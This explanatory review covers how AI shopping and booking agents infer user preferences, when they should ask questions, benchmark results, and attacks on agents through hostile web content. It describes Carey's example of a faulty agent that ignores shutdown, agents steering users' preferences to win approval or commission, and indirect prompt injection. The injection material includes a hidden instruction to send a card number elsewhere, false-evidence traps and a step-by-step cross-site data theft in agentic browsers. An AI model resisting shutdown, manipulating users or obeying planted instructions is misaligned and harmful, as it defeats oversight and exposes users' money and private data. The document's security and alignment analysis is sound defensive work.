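Any choice model a designer writes down will be somewhat inaccurate, and in the worst case even a tiny inaccuracy can cause a large error in the inferred reward function. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) shows this for tasks with continuous actions. It constructs a user whose behaviour differs from the assumed model by an arbitrarily small amount, yet whose inferred reward function is off by more than half the largest squared distance between any two candidates.

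Their construction changes the user's behaviour at exactly the actions the agent happened to observe, which real biases are unlikely to do. Under a smoothness condition on both the true and the assumed model, they prove that the expected squared error in the reward parameters is at most 2/*c* times the average divergence between the two models, where *c* measures how sharply the choice probabilities respond to the parameters. A more accurate model therefore lowers the limit on the error. In simulations, and with data from people playing a lunar-landing game, small modelling errors did not cause large errors in the inferred reward. However, the bound does not limit the harm from acting on the inferred parameters. An error of $2 in *w* makes little difference to most users but determines the booking for someone near $22.70.

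Systematic mistakes cause more trouble than random ones. In the simulations in *Human irrationality* (2021), wrongly assuming that a person's choices were merely noisy damaged the inference far more than the irrationality itself did. One example is a short-sighted person who sees only the nearest rewards. Similarly, a traveller might pick a low fare without noticing the baggage fee that follows, and an agent that assumes she saw the fee will infer that she doesn't mind paying for bags.

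The agent can also be wrong about which options the user had. If the cheaper flight had sold out before she booked last year, she never decided to pay $120 for four hours, and the estimate of $30 an hour has no basis. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (2021) shows that in the extreme case, the user's choice is the one she would like least among the options the agent assumes she had, and the agent updates strongly towards the opposite of what she wants. A fairly easy precaution for a shopping agent is to record the options that were on the screen along with the purchase.

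### Treating the goal as uncertain

In ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, the user acts as if nobody were watching, and the agent infers her preferences from her behaviour. Cooperative inverse reinforcement learning models them as partners in a game. Both receive the same payoff, which the user's reward function determines. Only the user knows that function, and the agent starts with a probability distribution over the candidates. Each observes the other's actions, so the agent can treat the user's actions as evidence about the reward function they share, and the user has a reason to act informatively.

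Hadfield-Menell and colleagues illustrate this with a user who makes two paperclips, two staples or one of each, after which the agent makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she thought only of her own output, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The agent would infer that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she instead makes one of each, her own output is worth 0.02 less, but if the agent takes this to mean that she is nearly indifferent, it makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

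The approach also gives the agent a reason to accept correction. If it is unsure of its goal, a user who cancels a booking has told it something about that goal, so it gains by complying. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, objects that this reason disappears if the agent's model of the user is wrong. He gives an example with these parts:

- A safe action is worth 1. A risky action is worth 2 to half of users and −50 to the other half.
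- In 10% of agents, a programming error flips the sign of the penalty, so that the risky action appears to be worth either 2 or 54.
- A faulty agent therefore takes the risky action whatever the user says, and ignores an instruction to shut down, because no belief it can hold about her makes stopping look better.

The user suffers the loss from a faulty agent 5% of the time, which lowers the expected value by 2.5. No other case is worth more than 2, so the overall expected value is negative however well the user behaves. If the designers instead hard-code the agent to stop on command, the user can secure an expected value of 0.9. This safeguard fails if the agent can find a route that avoids the point where the user could stop it.

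Carey's example uses a crude error, a flipped sign, and numbers chosen to make the point, but the agent in the airline example has a milder version of the same fault. It is uncertain about *w*, but its model leaves out loyalty, so it will attribute every correction to layovers. In *The Principal–Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence*, Hadfield-Menell (2021) proves that an agent can improve on its user's orders only by sometimes departing from them, and that if its model omits something she cares about, it may keep making bad choices indefinitely. He also shows that teaching can fail arbitrarily badly when the user and the agent interpret her signals differently, as would happen if the agent took one paperclip and one staple as a sign of carelessness. It is still standard to assume that the two share an understanding of this kind. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) follows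 the earlier literature in assuming that both sides know the agent's starting probabilities, although hardly any user of a shopping agent knows them.

### How well language models infer preferences

A language model has no explicit list of candidates or value of β. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) tested whether models still behave as if they updated on users' choices. Each of 624 simulated users had fixed preferences over departure time, duration, number of stops and price. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights and then learned which one the user chose. After every round, the researchers measured the model's accuracy on new sets of flights, where guessing would score 33%.

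| Source of the recommendation | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 37% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40% | 42% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | 51% |
| Llama 3 70B | 45% | 58% |
| Human participants (48 of the simulated users) | 39% | 47% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on the correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma 2 9B, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
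| Exact Bayesian calculation | 58% | 81% |

Most of the untrained models learned little after the first round. Neither asking them to reason step by step nor extending the interaction to 30 rounds helped much. Training did help, and it worked best with the recommendations of the exact Bayesian calculation, even though many of those were wrong. This is probably because a Bayesian guess is based only on the evidence so far, while a correct answer in an early round reflects knowledge the agent can't yet have.

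*Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* (Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues, 2026) examined the trained versions of Gemma 2 9B. The one trained on Bayesian guesses made the same recommendation as the exact calculation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the one trained on correct answers. The researchers could also partly recover the model's estimate of the user's preferences from the activity in its middle layers. The model trained on correct answers held more information about the user than it used in its recommendations. This fits an earlier result by Qiu and colleagues, who asked models to rate the user's preferences on a scale and then computed the recommendation from those ratings with ordinary code. That generally worked better than asking for a recommendation directly, and it also lets users read and correct the ratings.

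In a test with 500 real users, accuracy fell for every method, including the exact calculation, because people's choices did not always match the preferences they had stated. The untrained models did well from the first round, probably by guessing that people like cheap flights, but did not improve after that. The models trained on Bayesian guesses did improve, and they beat the exact calculation, whose choice model did not allow for users' mistakes.

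All of these models are small or old by the standards of 2026. Ellis and Huang got their 74% from past choices with a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Qiu and colleagues leave open whether models trained to reason at length share the weakness they found, so their scores for untrained models are weak evidence about current agents.

The trained models also did better on tasks they were not trained on. Gemma's accuracy rose from 37% to 66% on hotels and from 54% to 73% on a shopping task with real products. Their skill at inference carried over, but the models still learned each user's taste in hotels from her hotel choices. These tests don't show whether an agent could infer a user's taste in hotels from her choices of flights, which is closer to what a general shopping agent has to do.

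### Changing tastes and stored memory

The simulated users in both studies kept the same preferences throughout, and Tsvilodub and colleagues count it as a success that reordering the evidence did not affect the trained models. That is correct when preferences are fixed, but an agent that ignores order gives a booking from five years ago the same weight as one from last week, even if the user's preferences have changed since.

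Suppose the agent with a β of 0.02 has seen the user spend $120 of her employer's money to avoid four hours of layover five times. She then retires, and her *w* drops to 10. She would have to choose the cheaper flight eight times in a row before the agent went back to recommending A. Giving less weight to old choices would speed this up, but the agent would also forget preferences that haven't changed. This weighting wouldn't help with a user whose *w* is 40 on business trips and 10 on holiday, since the agent would need to know which kind of trip she was planning.

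Agents that keep a memory between sessions face a further problem, because they may store a conclusion without the evidence for it. After last year's booking, for example, an agent might note that the user "prefers short layovers". If she later mentions that she collects an airline's points, the agent can reconsider why she paid the extra $120 only if it kept the original record. Without that record, it will also find it harder to notice if someone has tampered with the note. Neither study tests this kind of memory, and Qiu and colleagues list consistent representations of a user across interactions as a question for future work.

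## Asking the user

When an agent can't tell from the request or past bookings which flight a user would prefer, it can ask her. Each question takes her time and attention, and an agent that asks about everything saves her little work. Decision theorists had worked out the basic rule by the 1960s. A question is worth asking if, on average, it improves the choice enough to justify the interruption.

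### The value of an answer

Suppose an agent assigns a 60% probability to *w* being $40 and a 40% probability to *w* being $10, the reverse of the earlier proportions.

- Booking B without asking is a mistake if *w* is 10, so its expected loss is 0.4 × 140, or $56.
- Booking A without asking is a mistake if *w* is 40, so its expected loss is 0.6 × 190, or $114.

If the agent can't ask, it should book B. If it can ask, and the user knows her *w* and answers truthfully, the agent will always book the right flight and the expected loss falls to zero. Her answer is therefore worth $56, and the agent should ask unless the interruption costs her more than that.

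Evidence from behaviour makes questions less valuable. In the previous section's example, a perfect answer would be worth $37 after the one old booking and only about $11 after a second. Unreliable answers are also worth less. If the user in this section's example misjudges her own preference 20% of the time, the expected loss after she answers is still $34, so asking gains only $22.

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give the general formula. Let V(*b*) be the expected utility of the best action under the agent's current probabilities *b*, and let *b*<sub>y</sub> be its probabilities after it hears answer *y*. Then

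value of a question = Σ<sub>y</sub> P(*y*) V(*b*<sub>y</sub>) − V(*b*)

They have a language model estimate each part:

1. The model lists what the user might want and gives each possibility a probability.
2. It drafts a few multiple-choice or yes-no questions.
3. For each question, it predicts how likely each answer is, how its probabilities would change, and how good the best action would then be.
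4. It subtracts the cost of asking. If any question still has a positive value, it asks the best one and repeats the process. Otherwise it acts.

Many simpler agents ask a fixed number of questions or keep asking until their confidence passes a threshold, and both methods ignore the stakes. In one of Dong and colleagues' tests, the agent earned 1 point for guessing an animal and 10 for diagnosing a disease. An agent that is 80% sure has ten times as much at risk in the second task, but with a single confidence threshold it would stop asking at the same level of confidence in both. Across four kinds of task and several question costs, the value calculation matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions.

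Another common method asks the question that is expected to reveal the most about the user. *Bayesian Preference Elicitation with Language Models* (2024) applies it to comparisons between pairs of options. This can waste her time. For instance, asking whether *w* is 30 or 60 would reveal a lot about her without changing the booking. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) criticises the method for this reason. The method makes more sense when the agent will use the answer again, since the difference between 30 and 60 could matter on the next trip.

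The value calculation can also miss useful questions, because agents usually consider one question at a time. *Active Collaborative Filtering* (2012) points out that two questions can be valuable together when neither is valuable alone. Suppose a third flight is $100 better than B for a user who has no bags to check and can leave before dawn, but $200 worse for anyone else. The two conditions are independent, and each has a 50% chance of being true. After one favourable answer, the third flight is still $50 worse than B on average, so neither question alone would change the booking. Asking both would gain $25 on average, but an agent that looks only one question ahead would miss this gain.

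### Preparing for unhelpful answers

The calculation also needs starting probabilities, which an agent may not have for an unusual decision. Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020) avoid this requirement in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*. They wanted to help a Los Angeles agency choose a policy for allocating scarce housing among homeless people. The decision requires moral trade-offs between efficiency and fairness, and there are no past choices from which to infer how the agency would make them. Preference surveys usually stop at about ten comparisons to avoid tiring people.

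One method keeps track of every set of preferences that fits the user's answers so far. It chooses questions assuming that each will get the least useful answer possible, then recommends the option whose worst case is best. One way to measure the worst case is regret, the amount by which an option falls short of the best one for that user.

Suppose the agent knows only that *w* lies between 0 and 60. Flight A's greatest regret is $410, at a *w* of 60, and B's is $250, at a *w* of 0, so without asking the agent would book B. It could ask one of these questions first:

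| Question | Greatest regret after "yes" | Greatest regret after "no" | Guaranteed limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is *w* above $50? | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| Is *w* above $10? | $140 | $0 | $140 |
| Is *w* above $30? | $0 | $80 | $80 |
| Is *w* above $22.70? | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Asking about $50 doesn't guarantee an improvement, because the agent would be no better off if the answer were "no". The method's guarantees suit a housing agency, which makes one consequential decision. They may be too cautious for a shopping agent, which could end up asking about preferences that almost nobody has.

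A wrong answer can do more damage than an unhelpful one. In *Interactive Preference Elicitation under Noisy Preference Models*, Escamocher, Pourkhajouei and colleagues (2024) note that methods like this often treat each answer as certain. If a user with a *w* of 10 misreads the last question and says yes, the agent permanently rules out her true preferences. Bayesian methods can handle such mistakes but take more computation. Escamocher and colleagues instead count how many of the user's answers would be mistakes under each candidate set of preferences, and keep the candidates whose count is lowest or close to it. Vayanos and colleagues also allow for a limited amount of error, so the objection applies mainly to simpler versions of their approach.

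### What an interruption costs

All of these rules weigh the value of a question against its burden on the user, which is harder to measure than a fare. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (2026) counts interruptions, then adds one penalty for questions that are hard to read and another for questions whose answers are unlikely to help. The count includes confirmations, which some deployers require as a safeguard before an agent pays or sends anything.

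How much a question disrupts the user also depends on when the agent asks it. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) cites older research which found that the timing of an interruption affects how well people at work do their task, and that they need time to recover from a badly timed one. Timing also affects how useful a question is. Before it searches, the agent doesn't know that $22.70 is the figure that matters, so it can only ask something general about layovers. Once it has found A and B, it can ask whether saving $250 is worth 11 more hours in an airport. On a longer task, though, the agent may have to discard work if it waits until it can ask the ideal question.

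Sometimes an agent does better to act and let the user object than to ask first. Suppose the ticket has free cancellation, and correcting a wrong booking takes effort that the user values at $5. If she always notices the mistake, booking B at once has an expected cost of 0.4 × $5 = $2, so there is almost no reason to ask. If she notices half the time, the expected cost is $29.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues built an agent that compares the value of asking with the value of acting and perhaps being corrected. When simulated users could easily correct its answers, it often calculated that asking would gain nothing. On a household planning task, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for an agent trained to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. It also did about 6 points better than an agent that always asked. Ordinary reasoning models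 did not adapt in this way, and generally asked fewer questions the more they reasoned.

### When the user has no settled answer

So far we have assumed that the user has a *w*, even if she sometimes misreports it. Psychologists have long doubted that people have such numbers. In the early 1970s Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic offered people two bets, one with a good chance of a modest prize and the other with a smaller chance of a larger one. Many chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. A fixed ranking of the bets can't explain both responses, and Slovic later argued that people often construct a preference as they answer.

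Baruch Fischhoff made a similar argument about surveys in 1991, as did James Bettman, Mary Frances Luce and John Payne about shopping in 1998. They argued that people have firm preferences about familiar matters but form other preferences from whatever the situation brings to mind, so the wording of a question can affect the answer. A traveller might refuse to pay $250 to avoid 11 hours in an airport, and also refuse to spend 11 extra hours in an airport to save $250. If she has never formed a true *w*, the agent won't uncover one by treating her inconsistency as noise and repeating the question.

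Corrections also depend on what the user already knows. A user who doesn't know that hiking boots come in different widths can't object when the agent orders a narrow pair.

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) turns this idea into a model of what an agent should do. In the model, the user starts with opinions about only some of the features that matter to her, and she forms others when the agent gives her the right kind of help. Which kind is right depends on which of three categories, taken from the economics of information, the feature belongs to.

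| Kind of feature | Example from clothing | What the user needs | What the agent should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Price, size | Nothing more | Ask a question |
| Experience | Sequins or glitter | To see real options | Show examples |
| Credence | Viscose or lyocell fabric | Technical knowledge | Explain the difference |

In a test of the model, 25 people imagined buying a sweater with an AI agent's help. Each person went through ten features, such as price, neckline and material. For each feature, they could state a preference or ask for examples or an explanation. Anyone who asked for help got it and then had another chance to answer.

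Every participant asked for help with at least one feature, and 44% used both kinds of help, examples and explanations. People stated a preference 85% of the time after seeing examples and 75% of the time after an explanation. Apart from gender, no feature fell into the same category for everyone, so an agent can't work from a fixed list of what to ask and what to explain.

The study is good evidence that a plain question often isn't enough. It is weaker evidence that the help produced real preferences, because it counted any written answer as a preference. Saracay and colleagues did not report whether people would have given the same answer a week later or been happier with the sweater.

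### The shopping benchmark

Saracay and colleagues then built CoShop, a benchmark in which agents recommend clothes, films and books to users of this kind. A language model simulates the users, but each user's target comes from a real person's records and is the last item that person bought or rated highly. There are 100 users for each type of product.

1. The agent talks with the user for up to five turns. It can search the catalogue and show her up to ten items.
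2. It searches more widely on its own.
3. It writes a report recommending five items.
4. The user picks one, judging only by the features she has formed a preference about. The pair succeeds if she picks the target.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 found the target 94.3% of the time when it was given the user's full preferences at the start. When it had to learn them in conversation, success fell to 27.6%. The highest score on any type of product was GPT-5.2's 56% for clothes, but its average across all three types was 27.7%. It averaged 57.0%, about twice as high, in a version where users could answer any question without needing examples or explanations for some preferences.

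The models asked plenty of questions and showed plenty of items, but none volunteered explanations of technical features. They also described items badly, often repeating features the user had already mentioned. When Saracay and colleagues replaced the descriptions with complete ones from the catalogue, GPT-4.1 mini's average rose from 36% to 46%. Giving agents the user's past ratings lowered accuracy for both models they tried, on all three types of product.

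The smaller and older GPT-4.1 mini also had the best average of the five models. It used all five turns, whereas GPT-5.2 ended 37% of its conversations after two turns and searched without further input from the user. Saracay and colleagues call this an execution bias. The larger models seem to have been trying to save the user's time, but they searched for something she had not yet described.

These scores need some caution, because a real shopper might be just as happy with a different sweater, which the benchmark would count as a failure. The simulated users' categories come from purchase statistics, and some are odd. For example, a book's author counts as a credence feature for every user, though most readers could say whether they like an author without a technical explanation. In other ways the simulation is easier than dealing with real shoppers, because its users form a preference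 after a single mention and never change their minds.

### Preferences that bend, change or cannot be met

Three other benchmarks also use simulated users to test related skills. *UserBench* (Qian, Liu and colleagues, 2025) has agents plan trips for people who only hint at what they want, for example by mentioning a packed schedule when they prefer direct flights. *COMPASS* (Qin, Bai and colleagues, 2025) has agents plan national park trips that must meet strict requirements and do as well as possible on a stated goal, such as the lowest price. *ACCORD* (2026) covers shopping and travel and includes preferences that change during the conversation.

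| Benchmark | What makes the task hard | Measure of success | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CoShop | The user has not formed some preferences | She picks her target item | 56% (GPT-5.2, clothes) |
| UserBench | The user only hints at her preferences | Score for one choice per booking, out of 100 | 33 (GPT-4o) |
| COMPASS | The agent must find one of the best trips | Trip is in the top 10% of those allowed | 58% (GPT-5) |
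| AcCoRD | Preferences are unstated, flexible, impossible or not yet formed | Every preference met | 29% (Claude Sonnet 4.5, shopping) |

The percentages measure different things, so they don't show which benchmark is hardest, but together they help show where agents fail. In UserBench, even the best model drew out only 26% of users' preferences by asking. When agents could offer several options for each booking, GPT-4o's score rose from 33 to 71, although it learned less about the user. It scored higher because it covered more possibilities, which helps a user who wants a shortlist but not one who wants the agent to buy.

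An agent can get a clear answer from the user about what she wants and still book a mediocre trip. In COMPASS the user states her goal, so finding it out is not the main difficulty. GPT-5 met all the strict requirements 87% of the time but found a trip in the top 10% only 58% of the time, and most other models had gaps of around 20 points or more between the two rates. Many agents stopped searching once they had something acceptable.

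AcCoRD separates four situations. The user may have a firm preference she hasn't mentioned, or one she would give up if necessary. She may want something that doesn't exist, such as a colour that is out of stock, in which case the agent should tell her and find out what she would accept instead. Or she may form a preference only when the agent mentions a feature, as when a traveller learns that one flight includes a meal.

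Claude Sonnet 4.5, the strongest model tested, satisfied firm unstated preferences fairly well, scoring 0.80 out of 1 in shopping and 0.88 in travel. For preferences that depended on the agent mentioning something, it scored only 0.23 in shopping. In travel it scored 0.65 on these, slightly better than its 0.61 on impossible requests. The gap between shopping and travel may come partly from catalogue size. The shopping site has over a million products, while the travel tasks offer about 14 options per booking, so an agent is much more likely to mention the right feature by accident in travel.

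The most recent models tested were GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in CoShop. All these models now have newer successors, so the scores may understate what agents can do in late 2026. But newer models did not always do better in these tests. GPT-4.1 mini led in CoShop, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that models ask less as they reason more. Both findings are reasons not to assume that newer models will solve the problem.

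### Too many questions and too few

An agent can ask unnecessary questions and still fail to learn some of the user's preferences. GPT-5.2 asked a median of nine questions in CoShop, and 20% of its questions were requests to confirm something users had already made clear. When one user asked for a film with "only mild action" and a strong female lead, the model spent several turns asking how strict each requirement was instead of looking for films. It also explained nothing, so it never elicited the preferences that needed an explanation.

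In UserBench, models mostly guessed too early and rarely asked endlessly. Allowing more turns did not reliably help, since the extra conversation was often repetitive or off topic. In AcCoRD, adding an instruction to think about uncertainty before each step cut Llama 3.1 70B's completion rate on travel tasks from 96% to 23%, because the model kept asking questions until it ran out of turns. The same instruction barely affected the GPT and Claude models.

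The way developers simulate users may encourage some of this. If a simulated user can answer any question without effort, an agent does best by asking everything at the start. Training or testing against such users therefore rewards a habit that real users would find tiring, and it doesn't teach the agent when to show an example instead.

### When helping becomes steering

An agent that helps a user form a preference has some control over what that preference is. Suppose she looks only at price and is leaning towards flight A. If the agent mentions the layovers, and she decides that avoiding each hour in the airport is worth $40, then B becomes $190 better for her. If it also mentions that A's fare is refundable, and she values that at $200, then A becomes $10 better. Everything the agent told her was true, but it could get her to book either flight by choosing when to stop giving her information.

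This can happen without bad intent. An agent trained to earn approval could learn to talk users into liking whatever is easiest to find, and their satisfaction would look like evidence of good service. A company that earns a commission on B would have a stronger reason to leave out the refund. In either case, the user can't easily detect the influence because the resulting preference feels like her own.

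None of the four benchmarks measures this danger directly. In CoShop, the user's target item fixes what she will prefer on each feature, so the agent can influence which features she forms preferences about, but not what she prefers. That makes success measurable, but it assumes that a persuasive explanation can't change her mind. AcCoRD gives credit when an agent mentions a feature that the user then wants, such as carbon-fibre plates in running shoes, but a salesperson trying to sell a more expensive shoe would mention them too.

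Fuller descriptions offer some protection, since an agent that lists every feature has less room to choose which ones the user sees. They also helped users find the right item in CoShop. But clothes in that catalogue have up to 77 features, and few people would read them all, so the agent still has to choose which to put first. It can at least tell the user about its choices. In one COMPASS example, GPT-5 told the user it was searching midweek dates because it expected them to be cheaper, which gave her a chance to disagree. It also limited the search to options with free cancellation, which she had not asked for and which may have hidden cheaper trips.

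## Hostile content in what the agent reads

Now suppose the page for flight A also contains an instruction, in white letters on a white background, for any AI agent to send the traveller's card number to another address. The traveller can't see it, but the model receives it along with the fares. This is indirect prompt injection, in which an adversary places text in material the agent reads so that the agent treats it as an instruction. (In direct injection, the adversary talks to the system himself.) Security specialists quoted in Clubic's *Une phrase cachée dans un mail suffit à manipuler une IA* say such text can be hidden in emails, images, QR codes, code libraries and web requests.

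### One stream of text

Gilles Walbrou of the security firm DataDome, who spoke to Clubic, compares the attack to SQL injection, an old way of attacking databases. A badly written booking site might paste the surname a customer types directly into a database command. If the customer types SQL, the database's command language, instead of a surname, the database may run it. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the surname separately. The database then interprets the command before it processes the surname, so it treats whatever the customer typed as a name, even if it looks like code.

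A language model has no separate slot for data. The user's request and the web pages the agent reads reach the model as one sequence of tokens, even if the program labels their roles. Developers train models to give a command in a web page less weight than one from the user. Trained models strongly tend to do this, but an adversary can sometimes overcome that tendency with the right wording. Some newer designs separate instructions from data outside the model, which limits what the agent can do.

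The agent can't ignore every instruction it finds, because its user wants it to follow some of them. Anthropic's receipt-filing agent has to read and follow the company's expense policy. A user might also ask her agent to deal with the requests in her manager's latest email. The model therefore has to judge which instructions the user wants followed, and the adversary tries to write an instruction that seems to be one of them.

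Hostile content can also do harm without containing any instructions. If a page falsely lists the user's preferred flight as sold out, even an agent that follows the user's wishes perfectly will book a different one. A filter that searches for commands would not flag the page, since "sold out" is ordinary text in a flight listing. The agent would have to check the claim against another source to catch the lie.

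### Which part of the agent the content affects

*AI Agent Traps* (Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) sorts hostile content into six classes, according to which part of an agent's work it interferes with.

| Class of trap | What it affects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Commands in parts of a page that people don't see |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Slanted wording, such as calling a product the industry standard |
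| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | False statements in a document collection the agent consults |
| Behavioural control | Action | Commands to find private data and send it elsewhere |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | A signal that sends similar agents after the same scarce resource |
| Human-in-the-loop | The person supervising the agent | A misleading summary that wins her approval |

The classes overlap. For example, the white-on-white line about the card number uses the first class to reach the agent without people seeing it, and the fourth to make the agent act.

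Content injection works because people and agents often read different versions of a page. A person sees the finished layout, while many agents read the page's code, which can include comments, labels for screen readers and text positioned off the screen. A website can also try to detect agents and send them a different page. A user who opened the same address to check would then see nothing unusual.

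This taxonomy is useful for finding gaps in a defence, but it doesn't measure how likely or harmful each attack is. The measurements that Franklin and colleagues report come from other teams, who counted different things. One team inserted instructions into the code of 280 web pages, which changed models' summaries in 15% to 29% of cases, depending on the model. In a benchmark called WASP, simple injections partly took control of agents in up to 86% of scenarios, but the attackers achieved their full goal much less often. An agent that starts to obey and then gets stuck counts towards the 86% figure but not as a full success.

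The evidence is also thinner for some classes than for others. According to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind study exposes six "traps"*, Franklin wrote on X that every type of trap has a documented proof of concept. The paper describes the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical and expected to emerge as agents become widespread. Both can be true, because a proof of concept shows only that an attack worked under some conditions.

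### False evidence and endless trails

Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, studied content that misinforms agents without commanding them. They built a program called POTEMKIN that sits between an agent and its tools and alters what the tools return. With it they ran two kinds of attack:

- False search results: the agent judged whether factual claims were true, using ten retrieved passages. The researchers replaced one, three or five of these with false passages, which Gemini 2.5 models had written. They measured how often the agent reached a wrong verdict, leaving out runs in which it declined to give one.
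- Structural traps: the agent followed references through a collection of 9,878 genuine academic papers. The researchers added fake papers that led to one another in a loop or to a dead end, and measured how often the agent visited one. It had ten tool calls per task, so every visit to a fake used up part of its budget.

The main experiments consisted of about 11,000 runs on five agents, all built on models from 2024. The researchers later repeated two of the tests on five newer models, running each test up to 100 times per model.

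| Agent | Wrong verdicts with five false passages | Runs that entered a trap |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58% | 95% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 25% |
| Llama 3 70B | 55% | 6% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 76% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 66% | 75% |
| GPT-5.2 | 39% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 58% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 47% | 99% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 48% | 84% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 52% | 71% |

Zhan and colleagues' figures don't show the trade-off described in their abstract, which says that resistance to one attack often increases vulnerability to the other. Llama 3 seems to fit the description, with many wrong verdicts and few traps, but it hardly used its tools. It followed references in only 8 of 450 runs and entered a trap in 7 of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the first five models on false passages. It also had the lowest trap rate, 51%, when the researchers counted only runs in which an agent followed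 references. Among the newer models, the two with the fewest wrong verdicts also entered the fewest traps.

The body of the paper makes a weaker but better-supported claim, that the two kinds of resistance are separate. A statistical model trained to predict the success of one attack did little better than guessing when applied to the other. Qwen 3.5 was in the middle of its group on false passages but fell into nearly every trap. A developer who has tested an agent only against false search results therefore can't assume that it will escape a loop.

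The newer models resisted false passages better, giving wrong verdicts 42% of the time on average, compared with 58% for the older ones. Excluding Llama 3, the average trap entry rate was 73% in both groups. But the newer models were better at leaving. Once inside, they spent 36% of their visits on fake papers, compared with about 55% for the older ones. Agents can also get stuck in loops without an adversary, as Bain's browser agents did on date pickers.

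Even a small share of false passages in the search results often misled the older agents. They were wrong 8% of the time with honest sources, 40% when one passage in ten was false, and 58% when five were. Style also mattered, though not in the way the researchers had expected. Passages in plain news prose led to wrong verdicts 55% of the time, against 42% for a formal style full of citations and 37% for hedged rumour. If shopping agents behave similarly, a dishonest seller could often mislead them with one page of plain, factual-sounding prose.

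They also found that the agents rejected true claims about twice as often when the wording was hedged ("results suggest") as when it was confident, but this finding needs more caution. Two of the five models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek V3, account for nearly all of the difference. The percentages appear to be based on about 15 claims per model, so the 20-point gap for each of those two would amount to three claims.

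The study used fact-checking and citation tasks and compared each agent's performance with how it did on honest sources. Rothschild's objection to measuring agents against an ideal applies here too, since a person who had to judge a claim from ten passages, five of them false, would also make mistakes. The agents also had no independent way to check what they read, whereas an agent booking a flight could look up B on the airline's own site.

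### Reading across websites

Browsers have long used a rule called the same-origin policy to defend against hostile pages. An origin is, roughly, one website. If a user has her bank open in one tab and an attacker's page in another, the policy stops the attacker's page from reading or changing the bank's. It also applies when one page embeds another in a frame, as many news sites do with advertisements. The browser enforces the rule itself, so an attacker can't get around it by writing a more persuasive page.

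An agentic browser has a built-in AI agent that can read pages and often click and type on them. Many useful tasks, such as comparing fares, require the agent to read several sites. According to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026), the browser keeps an interaction history of the user's instructions, the agent's observations and its responses, and the agent uses this history as context for its next step. Content from one site can therefore influence what the agent does on the next.

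Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, show how an attacker could exploit this. Both work at the University of Washington. Their basic attack has these steps:

1. The user visits the attacker's page, which embeds a page from another site that contains her private information.
2. She asks the agent to summarise what is on the screen.
3. The agent reads both pages, including an instruction the attacker has planted in his.
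4. Following that instruction, it types its summary, private information included, into a form on the attacker's page.
5. The form sends itself to the attacker.

Most sensitive sites now block other pages from embedding them, which limits this version of the attack. The attack also works in reverse, when a malicious advertisement takes information from the page around it.

The researchers tested seven agentic browsers in January and February 2026, one of them in two modes. They checked whether each agent could read embedded pages from other sites and whether it would type text when the user asked. They also told each agent to follow instructions on a page, as a rough test of how readily it would follow such instructions.

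| Browser | Reads embedded pages from other sites | Types text for the user | Types text when the page instructs it to |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | With permission | With permission |
| Brave Leo AI | No | No | No |
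| Edge with Copilot | No | No | No |
| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No |

Roesner and Kohlbrenner carried out the data theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where it worked in both directions. They inferred the risk for Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet because these agents had the abilities the attack needs. The researchers had no injection that worked on these agents, and the models refused the simple one they tried. OpenAI declined the researchers' report, saying it did not include a full end-to-end injection.

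OpenAI's objection has some merit, because the experiments don't show how often a real attacker would succeed. But the researchers' main point doesn't depend on how often attacks succeed. Browsers used to guarantee the separation between websites whatever a page contained, but in these four it now holds only as long as the model resists injection. The researchers argue that Claude for Chrome would be particularly dangerous if its model failed, because it can run code inside any page the user has open.

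The three most restrictive browsers avoid the problem by giving the agent much less input. Firefox, for instance, sends it only the text of the main page, and only when the user clicks a button. The researchers recommend that users avoid agentic browsers for now. Microsoft, which makes Edge, partly funded the research through gifts. All of these products may have changed since the tests.

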